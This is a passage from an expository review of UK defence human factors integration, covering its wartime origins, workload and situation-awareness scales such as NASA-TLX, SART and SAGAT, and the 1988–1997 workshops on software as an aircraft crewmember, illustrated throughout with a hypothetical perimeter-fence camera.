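# UK human factors integration and the evaluation of human-machine teams in defence

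## What human factors integration is and how it began, 1940s to 1990s

Human factors integration (HFI) is the process by which the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) tries to make sure that the equipment it buys suits the people who will operate, maintain and support it. In *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a 2016 briefing from the MOD's own HFI team, Anthony and Boardman describe its purpose as answering a question for every project: can these personnel, with this equipment and this training, do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions? Related research, much of it done in government laboratories, has examined how to measure what a machine demands of its operator and, since the 1980s, whether a machine can serve as a member of the crew. The resulting measures suited machines that behaved the same way in trials and in service. They are harder to apply to software that gets its behaviour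 from data and may keep changing after delivery. Such software also makes the project question harder to answer, because the equipment assessed may differ from the equipment later in use.

A contract clause that requires a system to be easy to use, or to avoid excessive workload, cannot be tested, and Anthony and Boardman give both as examples of bad drafting. They prefer requirements that specify a task, a time and a set of conditions. For a camera system on the perimeter fence of an air base, watched by one guard at a screen, such a requirement might read: "The guard shall report a person at the wire within thirty seconds, at night, in rain, in the seventh hour of a shift." A trial can show whether the system meets this requirement, provided that the guards, training and cameras in the trial resemble those the base will eventually have.

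### The terms and the domains

The Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), distinguishes three easily confused terms. Human factors is a body of knowledge about what people can and cannot do, drawn from psychology, physiology, anthropometry (the measurement of bodies) and other disciplines. Human factors engineering applies that knowledge to the design of equipment, displays and workplaces. Human factors integration (HFI) is the management activity of identifying a project's people-related risks, tracking them and making sure the project deals with them.

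The Ministry sorts the risks into five domains to help that person find them. Personnel covers how many people the system needs and what characteristics they must have. For the fence, this includes whether the base has enough guards with good enough eyesight to staff every night of the year. Training covers the skills people must acquire. Human factors engineering covers the screen, the alarm and the guardroom, as well as the analysis of which jobs to give the software. System safety and health hazards covers risks ranging from eye strain to a technician falling off the ladder while cleaning the lens. The organisational and social domain covers how people work together around the equipment, including whom the guard calls and whether that person believes the guard.

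The list had six domains in 2000 and seven by 2016, after the social and organisational domain was added. The 2024 guidance lists five because it merges manpower (the number of people) into personnel (their characteristics) and combines safety with health hazards, so it covers almost the same subject matter.

Confusion over the names has lasted longer than any version of the list. Harmer, Evans and Wilkinson, writing from BAE Systems, the Ministry's largest aerospace contractor, reported in *Shaping the Successful Implementation of Human Factors Integration* (2000) that even specialists mistook HFI for human factors engineering, and that the name had probably not helped the initiative. In 2016, Anthony and Boardman listed the same confusion as a current problem and added that on most projects attention drifts towards the engineering domain. The Ministry was still warning of the confusion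 in 2024. It matters because a team that takes HFI to mean screen design will improve the guard's screen but leave it to someone else to notice that the base has only one guard for a twelve-hour night.

### Cambridge in wartime

The knowledge on which HFI draws owes a good deal to the Second World War. In 1940 the RAF was losing aircraft to accidents as well as to the enemy. It suspected that fatigue was contributing to the accidents, and it expected its fighters to fly much longer sorties. Rolfe's *Two Cambridge Inventors* describes how the Air Ministry turned to its Flying Personnel Research Committee, one of whose leading members was Frederic Bartlett, professor of experimental psychology at Cambridge. Bartlett wanted to see how a skill deteriorates, and he thought the standard fatigue experiments too crude for this. They tested simple, isolated actions and could record only a decline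 in output, some stops and spurts, and a final collapse.

His junior colleague Kenneth Craik built the apparatus, which became known as the Cambridge Cockpit. Craik rejected the Link Trainer, then the standard flight simulator, because its pneumatic mechanism gave him no way to record performance in detail. Instead, he took the front end of a Spitfire from Farnborough and connected its controls and instruments through mechanical calculating gear, so that a pilot could "fly" on instruments for hours while the machine recorded every correction.

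G. C. Drew reported the first results in December 1940. According to the summary that Rolfe reproduces, tired pilots made more control movements than fresh pilots but misjudged their size and timing. They fixed on a single instrument and let the readings on the others drift far outside the range they would normally have tolerated. They overlooked signals at the edge of their attention, such as a falling fuel gauge. They did not know that their standards had slipped, and when they did notice poor results they tended to blame the apparatus. Counting control movements would therefore have suggested that tired pilots were working harder, while asking the pilots would have produced complaints about faulty instruments. Later attempts to measure an operator's state have faced both problems.

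The Cockpit experiments also raised a question of validity that later simulator studies share, which is whether a measure captures what its users think it does. Bloor (2025), in *The Cambridge Cockpit and the Paradoxes of Fatigue, 1940–1977*, recounts how a field study of landing accidents appeared to show that fatigue made no practical difference to operations. That finding and the Cockpit's can both be true, since a pilot may fly raggedly for an hour and still concentrate enough to land safely, and accidents are a coarse measure of skill. The Cockpit plainly recorded something real about tired pilots, but it was harder to establish whether what it recorded mattered to the RAF. Bloor regards the experiments as a challenge to the understanding of pilot fatigue even now.

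Norman Mackworth, another of the Cambridge group, devised a simpler experiment whose influence has lasted longer. He wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could usefully watch a screen. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second, and skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Observers had to report the skips. After half an hour they missed many more of them, and their performance stayed poor for the rest of the session, though a thirty-minute break restored it completely. Telling observers that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals made no difference, but a telephone message urging them to try harder improved their performance sharply. Shalev concludes that the average over a session hides the decline,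 which shows only when performance is tracked over time. The guard at the fence has a similar task to Mackworth's observers, but with far fewer signals to detect.

In 1944 the Medical Research Council turned the Cambridge group into an Applied Psychology Unit with Craik as its director. He died after a road accident the following year, aged 31. The Unit's *Progress Report* (1946) gives an early statement of the field's purpose. Every machine has a "display", the signals an operator must interpret, and a "control", the levers and wheels the operator uses to respond. Designing either without regard to what most ordinary operators do best leads to inefficiency, strain and accidents. Under Craik these problems had become the Unit's main concern. Magdalen Vernon's work on quick and accurate dial reading was already affecting the design of dials, and Mackworth's work had changed the equipment in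 RAF control rooms. HFES, the American professional society for the field, ranks the Cambridge studies among the earliest experiments on human factors in equipment design.

### From design guides to a management process

Engineers need findings of this kind written down in a usable form. Anthony and Boardman begin their chronology of HFI in 1971 with a guide called *Human Factors for Designers of Naval Equipment*. Def Stan 00-25, a standard for all three services, came next. It existed by 1983, because Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors for Designers of Equipment* (1987) replaced an issue dated 29 November 1983. However, the introduction to a successor standard, the Ministry's *Human Factors for Designers of Systems Part 3 Technical Guidance* (2008), puts the start of Def Stan 00-25 between 1987 and 2000.

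Def Stan 00-25 was a reference work that grew to fourteen self-standing parts on subjects such as body size, strength and stamina, visual displays, controls and maintainability. The Ministry later conceded that neither the numbering of the parts nor their order of publication gave the material a systematic treatment. Designers could look up how far a seated operator can reach, but the standard could not require project managers to check, before design began, whether the Army would have enough people to operate the equipment.

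The US Army's MANPRINT programme, short for "manpower and personnel integration", dates from the mid-1980s. It required weapon developers to consider the numbers, abilities, training and safety of the soldiers who would use a weapon, together with its engineering. The British Army adopted MANPRINT in the late 1980s, and an initiative across the three services followed. In 1989 the Ministry of Defence and its suppliers formed a joint working group.

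Harmer and colleagues give several reasons for HFI's appeal. The number of school leavers was falling, the labour market was becoming more competitive, and the British Army was about 6,000 people short when they wrote. The defence budget was split roughly equally between people and equipment, so a system that needed fewer operators saved substantial sums. Parliament had removed the Ministry's immunity from health and safety law in the mid-1980s. People also increasingly recognised that many accidents attributed to human error originated in poor displays or poor training. Only this last reason would have been familiar to Craik. The others concern staffing, money and legal liability, and they help to explain why HFI developed as a branch of procurement management, with science as one of several inputs.

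Sources disagree on when MANPRINT became HFI. Anthony and Boardman place the change in the late 1980s, while Harmer and colleagues say that the Ministry introduced the term in 1993. The later date is more likely, since the Ministry was still issuing a *MANPRINT Handbook* in December 1992. The Ministry made HFI compulsory on all defence acquisition projects in 1997 and has since rewritten both the process and the standard, whose latest version is Def Stan 00-251.

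### Deciding who does what

In human factors engineering, the decision that shapes most others is which tasks to give the person and which to give the machine. Engineers call this allocation of function. The classic method used two lists, one of what people do better and one of what machines do better. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, drew up the best-known pair in 1951 for air traffic control. He judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine without tiring and doing several things at once. The designer broke the mission into functions and assigned each one to the person or the machine according to the lists.

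British defence practice made allocation of functions a formal design stage. Part 12 of the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors for Designers of Equipment* (1989), which covers whole systems, places it after function analysis and before task synthesis, in which functions are assembled into jobs. Task description, task analysis, and the design of the workspace and the training programme follow, and evaluation comes last. This order suits engineers, who need to know what the machine will do before they build it, but it means that the team divides the functions before anyone has examined what sort of job the human functions add up to.

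Six years before Part 12 appeared, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why that is dangerous in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable, and automates whatever can be automated, still leaves the operator everything the designer could not work out how to automate. This leaves "an arbitrary collection of tasks", likely to include the hardest ones, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

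Bainbridge argued that one of those tasks, taking over when the automatics fail, requires manual skill. That skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching the system may have become a novice again. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plant would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time. Since something has usually gone wrong by then, the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

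The operator's other task is to monitor the system. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's finding that people cannot attend to a quiet display for much more than half an hour, and argued that operators therefore cannot do the monitoring they were kept in the system to do. An alarm can do it instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

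Bainbridge also saw a problem in 1983 with asking people to check a computer's decisions, and it matters more now than it did then. A plant's owners install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She asked by what standard the operator should judge if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. She called the operator's monitoring task impossible. Where someone must check the details, she thought the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

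*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper, mostly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. It reports no new experiment, and part of it is openly conjecture, such as the worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators whom nobody would replace. Its case rests on its reasoning and on Mackworth's result. Bainbridge suggested a spell of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, better alarms, and automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is cheap and safe, which it is not for an aircraft in flight. These remedies cost money, and they cost most where the automation works best, because an operator who hardly ever intervenes gets only the practice the employer pays for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the argument more than forty years later, and gives first place to the claim that a more advanced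 control system makes its operator's contribution more crucial.

Bainbridge agreed with earlier critics of the lists. She wrote that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", because it took no account of how the two would work together or how the person would stay competent. She preferred to have the computer help with human decisions by advising, catching errors and taking on work when the load rose. But she cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Only a test of the operators and the aid together could have revealed this.

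### The laboratories

British defence researchers took up this kind of computer assistance in the 1980s, mainly for aircrew. The Cambridge unit was no longer central. Its military work continued into the 1980s but took up a shrinking share of its effort, according to MRC CBU's *How APU and CBU Research has helped shape the world*. The leading centre for aircrew research was Farnborough, where the RAF had opened its Institute of Aviation Medicine in 1945.

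The Ministry merged its main non-nuclear research establishments into the Defence Research Agency in 1991, and the Institute's human factors research moved into the Agency a few years later. In 1995 the Agency became the core of a larger body, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA). In 2001 the government split DERA in two. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) stayed inside the Ministry to do the work ministers wanted to keep in government, and the larger part became QinetiQ, a company that the government later sold. Because of these changes, a single author's papers from this period appear under several organisations' names, even though the line of work is often the same.

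### Fixed, adaptive and learned machines

The machines also changed, and "automation" now covers several things that an evaluator has to distinguish. The fence camera can illustrate all of them.

In its simplest form, the camera is fixed automation, which follows rules set by its designers and does not change between test and use. It sounds an alarm whenever something larger than a dog crosses a line on the image. Every deer that crosses the line will set it off, so the guard will learn to expect these alarms, and a trial in June will still be good evidence of how the camera behaves in December.

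Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's state, usually by rules written in advance. For example, after five alarms in ten minutes, a system might start sorting them itself and show the guard only the most serious. Its behaviour varies from hour to hour, but a designer wrote both modes and the rule for switching between them, so a test team can force the switch as often as it likes and see whether the guard notices.

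A learned partner gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers supply thousands of labelled clips of people, deer and windblown plastic, and training adjusts the software until its labels match theirs. If the engineers then freeze the software, it will treat the same image the same way in December as in June, much as fixed automation would. But nobody wrote the rule it follows, so no one can look up how it will respond to a man crawling under a tarpaulin if the clips contained nothing similar. The human monitor Bainbridge described could not keep up with the computer's reasoning, and now has no written reasoning to consult afterwards either.

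More often the contractor will retrain the software and release a new version, say every three months. The new version may catch more intruders overall but miss some that the old one caught. If so, the guard's sense of when to doubt the software will be out of date as soon as the new version arrives. The Ministry already expects projects to apply HFI to changes made while equipment is in service, such as mid-life updates. Those updates come years apart, which leaves time for a new trial and a training course.

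The last possibility is a system that keeps learning in use. The camera software might, for example, treat each alarm the guard dismisses as a correction. If a guard in the seventh hour of a night shift, well past Mackworth's half hour, starts dismissing alarms without looking, the software will raise fewer alarms just when he is least likely to notice anything himself. The software would have learned his habits, and by December neither the guard nor the camera would be the same as in a trial held in June.

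## Scales for workload and situation awareness, 1986 to 1999

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up, and a contract can limit it only if it can be measured. Counting the intruders a guard catches is not enough, because a guard near his limit may catch as many as one with capacity to spare, and the difference shows only on a busier night. By the 1980s the most common way to measure workload was to ask the operator. British trials made wide use of an American questionnaire. The government laboratories at Farnborough wrote their own scales and applied the same approach to situation awareness, which is what a person knows about what is happening and what will happen next.

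### The NASA Task Load Index

NASA issued its Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in 1986. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the operator as well as the task, so two guards watching the same screen can truthfully report different workloads.

The index grew out of sixteen experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to simulated flight, in which people rated their overall workload and nine factors that might contribute to it. The overall ratings varied widely between people doing the same task, with a standard deviation often as large as half the mean, partly because some people were rating time pressure and others how hard they had tried. Hart and Staveland therefore decided to ask about the contributing factors separately. They dropped three of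 the nine, including fatigue, so the index has no question about tiredness, even for a guard who has just worked a twelve-hour night. Fatigue ratings had seldom risen and fallen with workload, although few of the experiments had set out to tire anyone.

Six subscales remained. For each one the operator marks a line twelve centimetres long between two extremes, and the analyst converts the mark to a number from 1 to 100. The operator also goes through the subscales in pairs, choosing from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. Six subscales make fifteen pairs. The number of times the operator chooses a subscale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted mean:

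Workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The table works through an invented case, a guard on a windy night when the camera software keeps raising false alarms.

| Subscale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, looking, remembering | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
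| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | Success in meeting the goals, from good (low) to poor (high) | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Total | | | 15 | 960 |

Dividing 960 by 15 gives a workload of 64. A plain average of the six ratings would give 52, because it would count the physical demand of sitting in a chair as heavily as the frustration of the alarms. A designer can also use the weights to decide what to fix first, in this case the false alarms.

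The Performance scale is awkward because operators who think the job went well report a lower workload. A guard who misses an intruder without knowing it will therefore lower his own workload score.

Hart and Staveland tested the finished index on thirteen laboratory tasks, including memory tests, mental rotation, tracking a moving target and a simulated supervisory job. Six men did each task in at least eight blocks of trials. The six ratings together accounted for 78 to 90 per cent of the variation in the men's ratings of overall workload, depending on the group of tasks. But this compares one set of opinions with another from the same six people, and the researchers acknowledged that there was no objective standard of workload to check either against. Speeding up the supervisory job gave better evidence. Average workload rose from 47 in the easiest version to 73 in the hardest, while the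 men's average score on the job fell from 700 to 200.

The index is also quick to complete, taking under a minute for the ratings and about two more for the paired comparisons. Scores depend somewhat on how the operator records them. Ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than ratings on paper, although the pattern across tasks was almost identical. Ratings repeated four weeks later correlated at 0.83 with the first set. A trials team can therefore compare two versions of a guardroom if it uses the same method for both, but it has much less reason to treat a score of 60 as a limit that means the same thing everywhere.

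A deeper objection is that the scores' meaning is unclear. According to *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, ratings often disagree with physiological measures and with performance, which raises the possibility that the three do not reflect a single thing called workload. Hart and Staveland partly answered this by arguing that people who feel overloaded may drop tasks or accept lower standards even when the demands are objectively light, so the feeling affects their work whether or not physiological measures detect it.

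### DRAWS and the prediction of performance

The Defence Research Agency developed its own workload scales, DRAWS, in the first half of the 1990s. Three of the scales measure the demands of taking in information (input demand), interpreting it and deciding what to do (central demand), and responding (output demand). The fourth measures time pressure. The operator rates each from 0 to 100 and can do so aloud while working, so the ratings can track changes in workload as a task gets harder or over a long watch like Mackworth's.

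Dividing workload by stage also made it possible to predict workload. The Agency based a model called Prediction of Operator Performance (POP) on the scales. It starts from the demands of each task done alone and estimates how much the tasks will interfere when one person does them together. For the guard at the fence, watching the screen is mostly input, judging whether a shape is a deer or a man is mostly central, and speaking to the patrol by radio is mostly output. Listening to the patrol's reply is input again, so it competes with watching the screen. A designer can run this calculation before the guardroom is built, whereas the NASA index requires a guard who has already done the job.

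The workload forecast can be no more accurate than its inputs, which are people's ratings or an analyst's guess at those ratings. It also depends on a list of tasks. If the design team omits a task, such as working out why the software has stopped producing output, the model will predict too low a workload.

### Situation awareness and SART

The term "situation awareness" began as aircrew slang. R. M. Taylor of the RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine thought it probably came from American F-15 crews, "because they need it and sometimes lack it". His paper is in AGARD's *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations* (1990), the proceedings of a NATO research meeting held in Copenhagen in October 1989. Pilots of advanced fighters had been flying into the ground, apparently unaware of it. In a survey of Dutch pilots presented at the same meeting, 29 per cent of F-16 pilots described a severe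 loss of awareness. This typically happened in air combat, when a pilot knew where his target was but had lost track of his own position or of the ground.

Taylor therefore considered workload less important to measure than situation awareness. He judged that a pilot with an ideal workload but no idea of what was going on was probably worse off than one who was overworked but aware. He also wanted a measure in the aircrew's own terms, so he began by interviewing 84 RAF aircrew about what they thought awareness consisted of.

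The first group described flights on which awareness had been high or low, and Taylor's team reduced these to 29 typical scenarios, including an approach to an unfamiliar airfield in bad weather and air combat over familiar country with a clear horizon. The team then showed fifteen test aircrew three scenarios at a time and asked each man what two of them had in common, in terms of awareness, that the third lacked. Psychologists call this a repertory grid, and its advantage is that people give their own answers instead of choosing from a list. It produced 44 distinctions, many of them near duplicates. Taylor cut these to ten by statistically analysing how the men rated the scenarios on each one, and later sorted the ten into three groups.

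The result was the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. The operator rates each construct from 1 (low) to 7 (high):

- **Demand on attention:** how unstable the situation is, how complex it is, and how many things in it are changing.
- **Supply of attention:** how alert the operator is, how hard he is concentrating, how he divides his attention, and how much mental capacity he has to spare.
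- **Understanding:** how much information he has taken in, how good it is, and how familiar the situation is.

The analyst adds up each group and combines the totals:

SA = U − (D − S)

Here U is understanding, D is demand and S is supply. Suppose the guard's ratings after the windy night total 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply. Demand minus supply is −5, so the score is 14 minus −5, or 19. The lowest possible score is −14, with understanding at its minimum (3), demand at its maximum (21) and supply at its minimum (4). The highest is 46, with understanding at 21, demand at 3 and supply at 28. The formula treats awareness as understanding, reduced when the situation requires more attention than the operator has and increased when the operator has attention to spare. Supply has four scales and understanding has three, so attention can change the score more than knowledge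 can.

Taylor checked the three groups of constructs with a new set of twelve tactical decisions, which Tornado crews had described for a study of trust between crew members. Twenty-four pilots rated the six pilot decisions and nineteen navigators rated the six navigator decisions. They scored each decision on the ten constructs, the three group headings and the degree of situation awareness involved. The constructs fell roughly into the expected groups, except that familiarity grouped with spare capacity and division of attention instead of with understanding.

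The pilots' answers give the formula little support. Their ratings of situation awareness correlated at 0.42 with understanding, but at only 0.04 with demand and 0.08 with supply, the formula's other two terms. Demand and supply correlated with each other at 0.60, presumably because people concentrate harder when more is happening. Among navigators, awareness correlated with all three terms, and Taylor suggested that the two roles might call for different styles of attention.

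Taylor saw little value in a single rating of awareness because he thought it could not show a designer what was wrong. In the AGARD paper he recommended using at least the three group ratings. He also noted that everyone in his study had rated imagined flights, and that the scale still needed testing on real tasks.

### SAGAT

In the same volume, Mica Endsley, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Northrop, proposed testing what pilots knew instead of asking them how aware they felt. She divided situation awareness into three levels. At the first, a person perceives the things around him, such as when the guard sees a shape on the screen. At the second, he understands what they mean, for example that the shape is a man heading for the wire. At the third, he predicts what will happen next, for example that the man will reach the wire in half a minute. Endsley treated all three levels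 as separate from decisions and performance, because a pilot can understand a situation and still choose badly, or fail to understand it and succeed by luck.

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, runs in a simulator. The simulation stops at a moment the pilot cannot predict, and the displays and outside view go blank. A computer then presents a random selection of questions about that moment, such as how high the pilot was flying or where an enemy aircraft was. The questions cover both vital and secondary matters, so pilots cannot prepare by attending only to the subject of the trial. The analyst compares the answers with the simulator's records. Where a question calls for judgement, such as which threat is the most urgent, a panel of experts may have to supply the right answer.

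Someone must work out what the pilot needs to know before the questions can be written. Endsley did this for air combat by analysing pilots' goals and interviewing them at length, which produced 36 questions. The effort this takes is one reason a trials team might prefer SART, which uses the same ten questions for everyone.

Endsley's AGARD paper reports two studies of the effects of freezing a simulation to question pilots. The first tested whether pilots forget the answers before they can give them, and the second tested whether the interruption disrupts the rest of the flight. Both used experienced fighter pilots in a simulated fight between two aircraft and four. In the first study, six pilots flew fifteen trials and answered the whole battery of questions in random order after each stop. Their answers were no less accurate five or six minutes into the freeze than at its start. In the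 second, five teams flew trials with no stops or with one, two or three, lasting half a minute, one minute or two minutes. Neither the number of stops nor their length made a statistically significant difference to the number of aircraft shot down or lost.

The first result is more convincing, although the pilots were answering questions throughout and had nothing else to distract them. In the second study, Endsley found no effect, but she tested only five teams, in a kind of combat where, as she said, performance varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to awareness. She treated this result with caution and advised including some trials without stops as a check. Neither study shows that pilots who score well on SAGAT fight better, which she was still investigating.

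### Self-rating against questions with known answers

Endsley's main argument against self-rating was that pilots cannot report what they do not know. A pilot may feel fully aware when there is an enemy behind him that he has not noticed. The tired pilots in the Cambridge Cockpit had the same difficulty. Endsley added that the outcome of a flight will affect any rating given afterwards, because a pilot who has won is likely to say his awareness was good even if he won by luck.

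Critics have also objected that SART partly measures workload and confidence. It includes workload by design, since demand and spare capacity could appear on any workload scale. If the guard's totals on a quiet night are 8 for understanding, 5 for demand and 16 for supply, his score is 19, the same as on the windy night, although he understands much less of what is going on. Confidence affects the understanding ratings, because a guard who has believed a false report will say that he had plenty of information and that it was good.

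SART's defenders reply that an operator's own sense of awareness matters because people act on it. A pilot who feels he has lost track of the situation may break off an attack, and one who feels sure of it will press on, whether or not he is right. They also point out that the questions do not interrupt the task. Taylor proposed the three-question form for flight trials, where researchers cannot pause the flight and block the pilot's view.

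Both replies are sound, but they support SART only as a measure of how aware a person feels. A high score is weak evidence that a new display has given the pilot an accurate understanding of the situation. Testing that requires questions with known answers. There is a good case for using both methods where a simulator allows it, because neither alone would identify a guard who rates his understanding highly but gets the questions wrong, and he is more dangerous than one who knows he is lost.

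The dispute is partly about what situation awareness is, since each scale follows its designer's theory, as Salmon et al. observe in a later British comparison, *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. Another method, SPAM, tries to avoid SAGAT's freeze by asking operators factual questions while they work with their displays in view. Endsley (2021) was still comparing the two methods three decades after the Copenhagen meeting, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve situation awareness, yet testers have no single standard way to measure it.

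### What the scales assume about the machine

None of these scales has an item directly about the machine. The NASA index treats the machine as part of the task, so a guard frustrated by the software and a guard equally frustrated by the weather give the same rating. Reusing the index's weights also assumes that the kind of task has not changed. Hart and Staveland found that the weights for task demands held steady when people repeated a task, but in those experiments the equipment behaved the same way each time. If a new release of the camera software changes the guard's job from spotting intruders to checking the software's decisions, a team that reuses the old weights will be scoring his previous job.

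DRAWS can register such a change as it happens, because the operator can keep giving ratings. The prediction model, however, requires the analyst to know in advance which tasks the machine will do and which it will leave to the person. It therefore suits a design with a settled allocation of function, or adaptive automation whose rules for handing work back are available to the analyst.

SAGAT requires every question to have a right answer that the experimenter can find. The simulator's records give the right answer for altitude, for example. The experimenter can also fairly ask the guard what the camera software will do next, which is perhaps the most important question at Endsley's third level. The experimenter can look up the answer in the design if the software's behaviour is fixed. If the behaviour is learned, the experimenter would have to let the software run on from the freeze to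 see what it did, and the answer would hold only for that version.

SART assumes that operators can judge the information a machine gives them. Of its ten constructs, information quality is the closest to a question about the machine, and a guard rates it from what he sees on the screen. If the software wrongly labels a crawling man as windblown plastic, the guard sees a clear picture with a plausible label and has good reason to rate information quality 7, the highest score.

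## The electronic crewmember workshops, 1988 to 1997

While working on SART at Farnborough, R. M. Taylor also helped organise a series of workshops on whether software could serve as a member of an aircraft's crew. The workshops made teamwork a subject of British defence human factors. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), the proceedings of the third workshop, traces the idea to talks between American, British and West German researchers after the US Air Force began its Pilot's Associate programme in 1985. In April 1987, American speakers told meetings in London and Swansea how a pilot might share work with an "electronic crewmember". Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether the two really made a team, and why anyone would still need the pilot.

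The three air forces held the first workshop at Ingolstadt in Bavaria in 1988 and the second there in 1990. The end of the Cold War, and the reorganisations that came with it, delayed the third workshop, in Cambridge, until September 1994. A fourth followed in 1997. The first three workshops had questions as titles: "Can They Work Together?", "Is the Team Maturing?" and "Can We Trust the Team?" In 1990 and 1994 the participants heard papers for half the meeting, then split into six mixed teams of aircrew, cockpit designers and specialists in artificial intelligence.

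### The Mission Management Aid

An electronic crewmember was software meant to do some of the work of a second person in the cockpit. Air forces were moving towards single-seat aircraft while the amount of information in the cockpit kept growing. Most designs were knowledge-based systems, in which a computer applied rules that engineers had written from experts' accounts of how they made decisions. France and Germany each had a project of this kind.

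The British project was the Mission Management Aid, a five-year programme that the Ministry of Defence's research establishment at Farnborough and the main British avionics companies began in 1988. At Cambridge, J. M. Davies of British Aerospace described how it was developed. Her team interviewed staff at two RAF stations, the Boscombe Down test centre and the company's own airfield, and found that a pilot has four jobs throughout a mission: managing position, time, fuel and electronic warfare. The team broke each job into tasks and recorded what triggers each task, what information it needs, how the pilot decides and what happens next.

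One task was to check whether the aircraft could reach its next waypoint on time. The software worked out the speed required and, if that speed was above the limit, warned the pilot and gave advice about the waypoint. Otherwise, it recalculated the fuel needed at that speed and warned the pilot if the combat reserve would run out. Davies said this sequence copied the mental arithmetic aircrew already did, and that all the tasks were deterministic, rule-based and triggered by events.

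Nine aircrew tried the system in a simulated attack on a power station in the Harz mountains. When the attack time slipped by three minutes, the software suggested flying an orbit to use up the time. When the navigation system degraded, it advised flying higher above the ground, and the pilot could accept or refuse. It also did some things without being asked, such as releasing chaff and flares when a missile battery detected the aircraft and it was too late to change route. The aircrew judged how well the software had done each task and chose how much authority it should have: to act without telling the pilot, to act and report, or to wait for an instruction.

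They had doubts about its defensive choices and its automatic weapon aiming, and about giving it responsibility for position and electronic warfare. They would consider its decisions valid only if the sensor data were highly reliable. Even a correct rule for evading a missile battery will send the aircraft the wrong way if the sensors give the wrong position for the battery.

### Who would do the adapting

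According to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of the second workshop, the mixed teams concluded that for the near future the pilot would adapt to the machine, because no AI system of the time truly learned.

Attendees had heard about one use of machine learning, by Keith Levi and colleagues at the American company Honeywell. Their program used a single example of a pilot in a simulator escaping a missile radar. It explained the manoeuvre from general rules about aircraft and radar, then turned that explanation into a new rule for Pilot's Associate. The learning took place on the ground, where engineers could read and correct the rule before anyone flew with it, and the cockpit software itself would have stayed fixed.

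This made evaluation simpler, because if only the pilot changes during a trial, any improvement over successive flights must come from the pilot's learning or from differences between the flights.

### Principles for a team of two

At the same meeting, S. J. Selcon and Taylor, both of the RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine, tried to define what would make a pilot and a computer a team. They started from the social psychology of small groups, in which a team has clearer goals, roles and structure than other groups. Their model has four components: the team's goals, its resources, the structure that gives members access to those resources, and the processes by which members communicate. Results feed back into the team, which may then acquire new expertise or divide the work differently. They built an audit from the model, with five questions on each component.

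| Component | What the audit looks for |
|---|---|
| Goals | Clear objectives; a shared understanding of them; awareness when they change; importance to the mission; a high chance of success |
| Resources | Enough expertise; readiness to use it; variety; ability to combine it; ability to add to it |
| Structure | Organisation around the objectives; access to expertise; cohesion; allocation of tasks in real time; degrees of independence |
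| Processes | Several means of communication; a two-way flow; turns at leading; shared knowledge of the situation; trust |

Selcon and Taylor drew specific advice from the model. Computers are better at combining many uncertain pieces of information statistically, and people are better at judging what to do with the result, so in a decision under uncertainty the computer should do the first part and then hand over to the person. When either could do a task, the choice should depend on wider aims, such as keeping the pilot aware of the situation. The machine might have to take control if high acceleration made the pilot black out. They also noticed that software that decides what a pilot sees is already doing part of a leader's job, whatever the formal chain of command.

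They were wary of interfaces that learn, because an interface that adapted to a pilot's behaviour without enough reference to the goals of the task could pick up his bad habits. They proposed giving both pilot and computer feedback on whether they were achieving those goals. The fence camera that treats each dismissed alarm as a correction has this fault, since it learns from what the guard does and has no information about whether anyone got through the fence.

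The principles rest on an analogy with human teams, and Selcon and Taylor acknowledged that a human-electronic crew might have characteristics of its own. They also thought the model depended on a high degree of trust, without which an operator might refuse to use the machine. Taylor and Selcon later used the audit to compare pilot-navigator crews with single pilots and their avionics, which gave some idea of where machines fell short. Only four of the twenty items differed significantly: two-way communication, shared initiative, common knowledge and trust. All four belong to the processes component.

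### Riley's model of reliance

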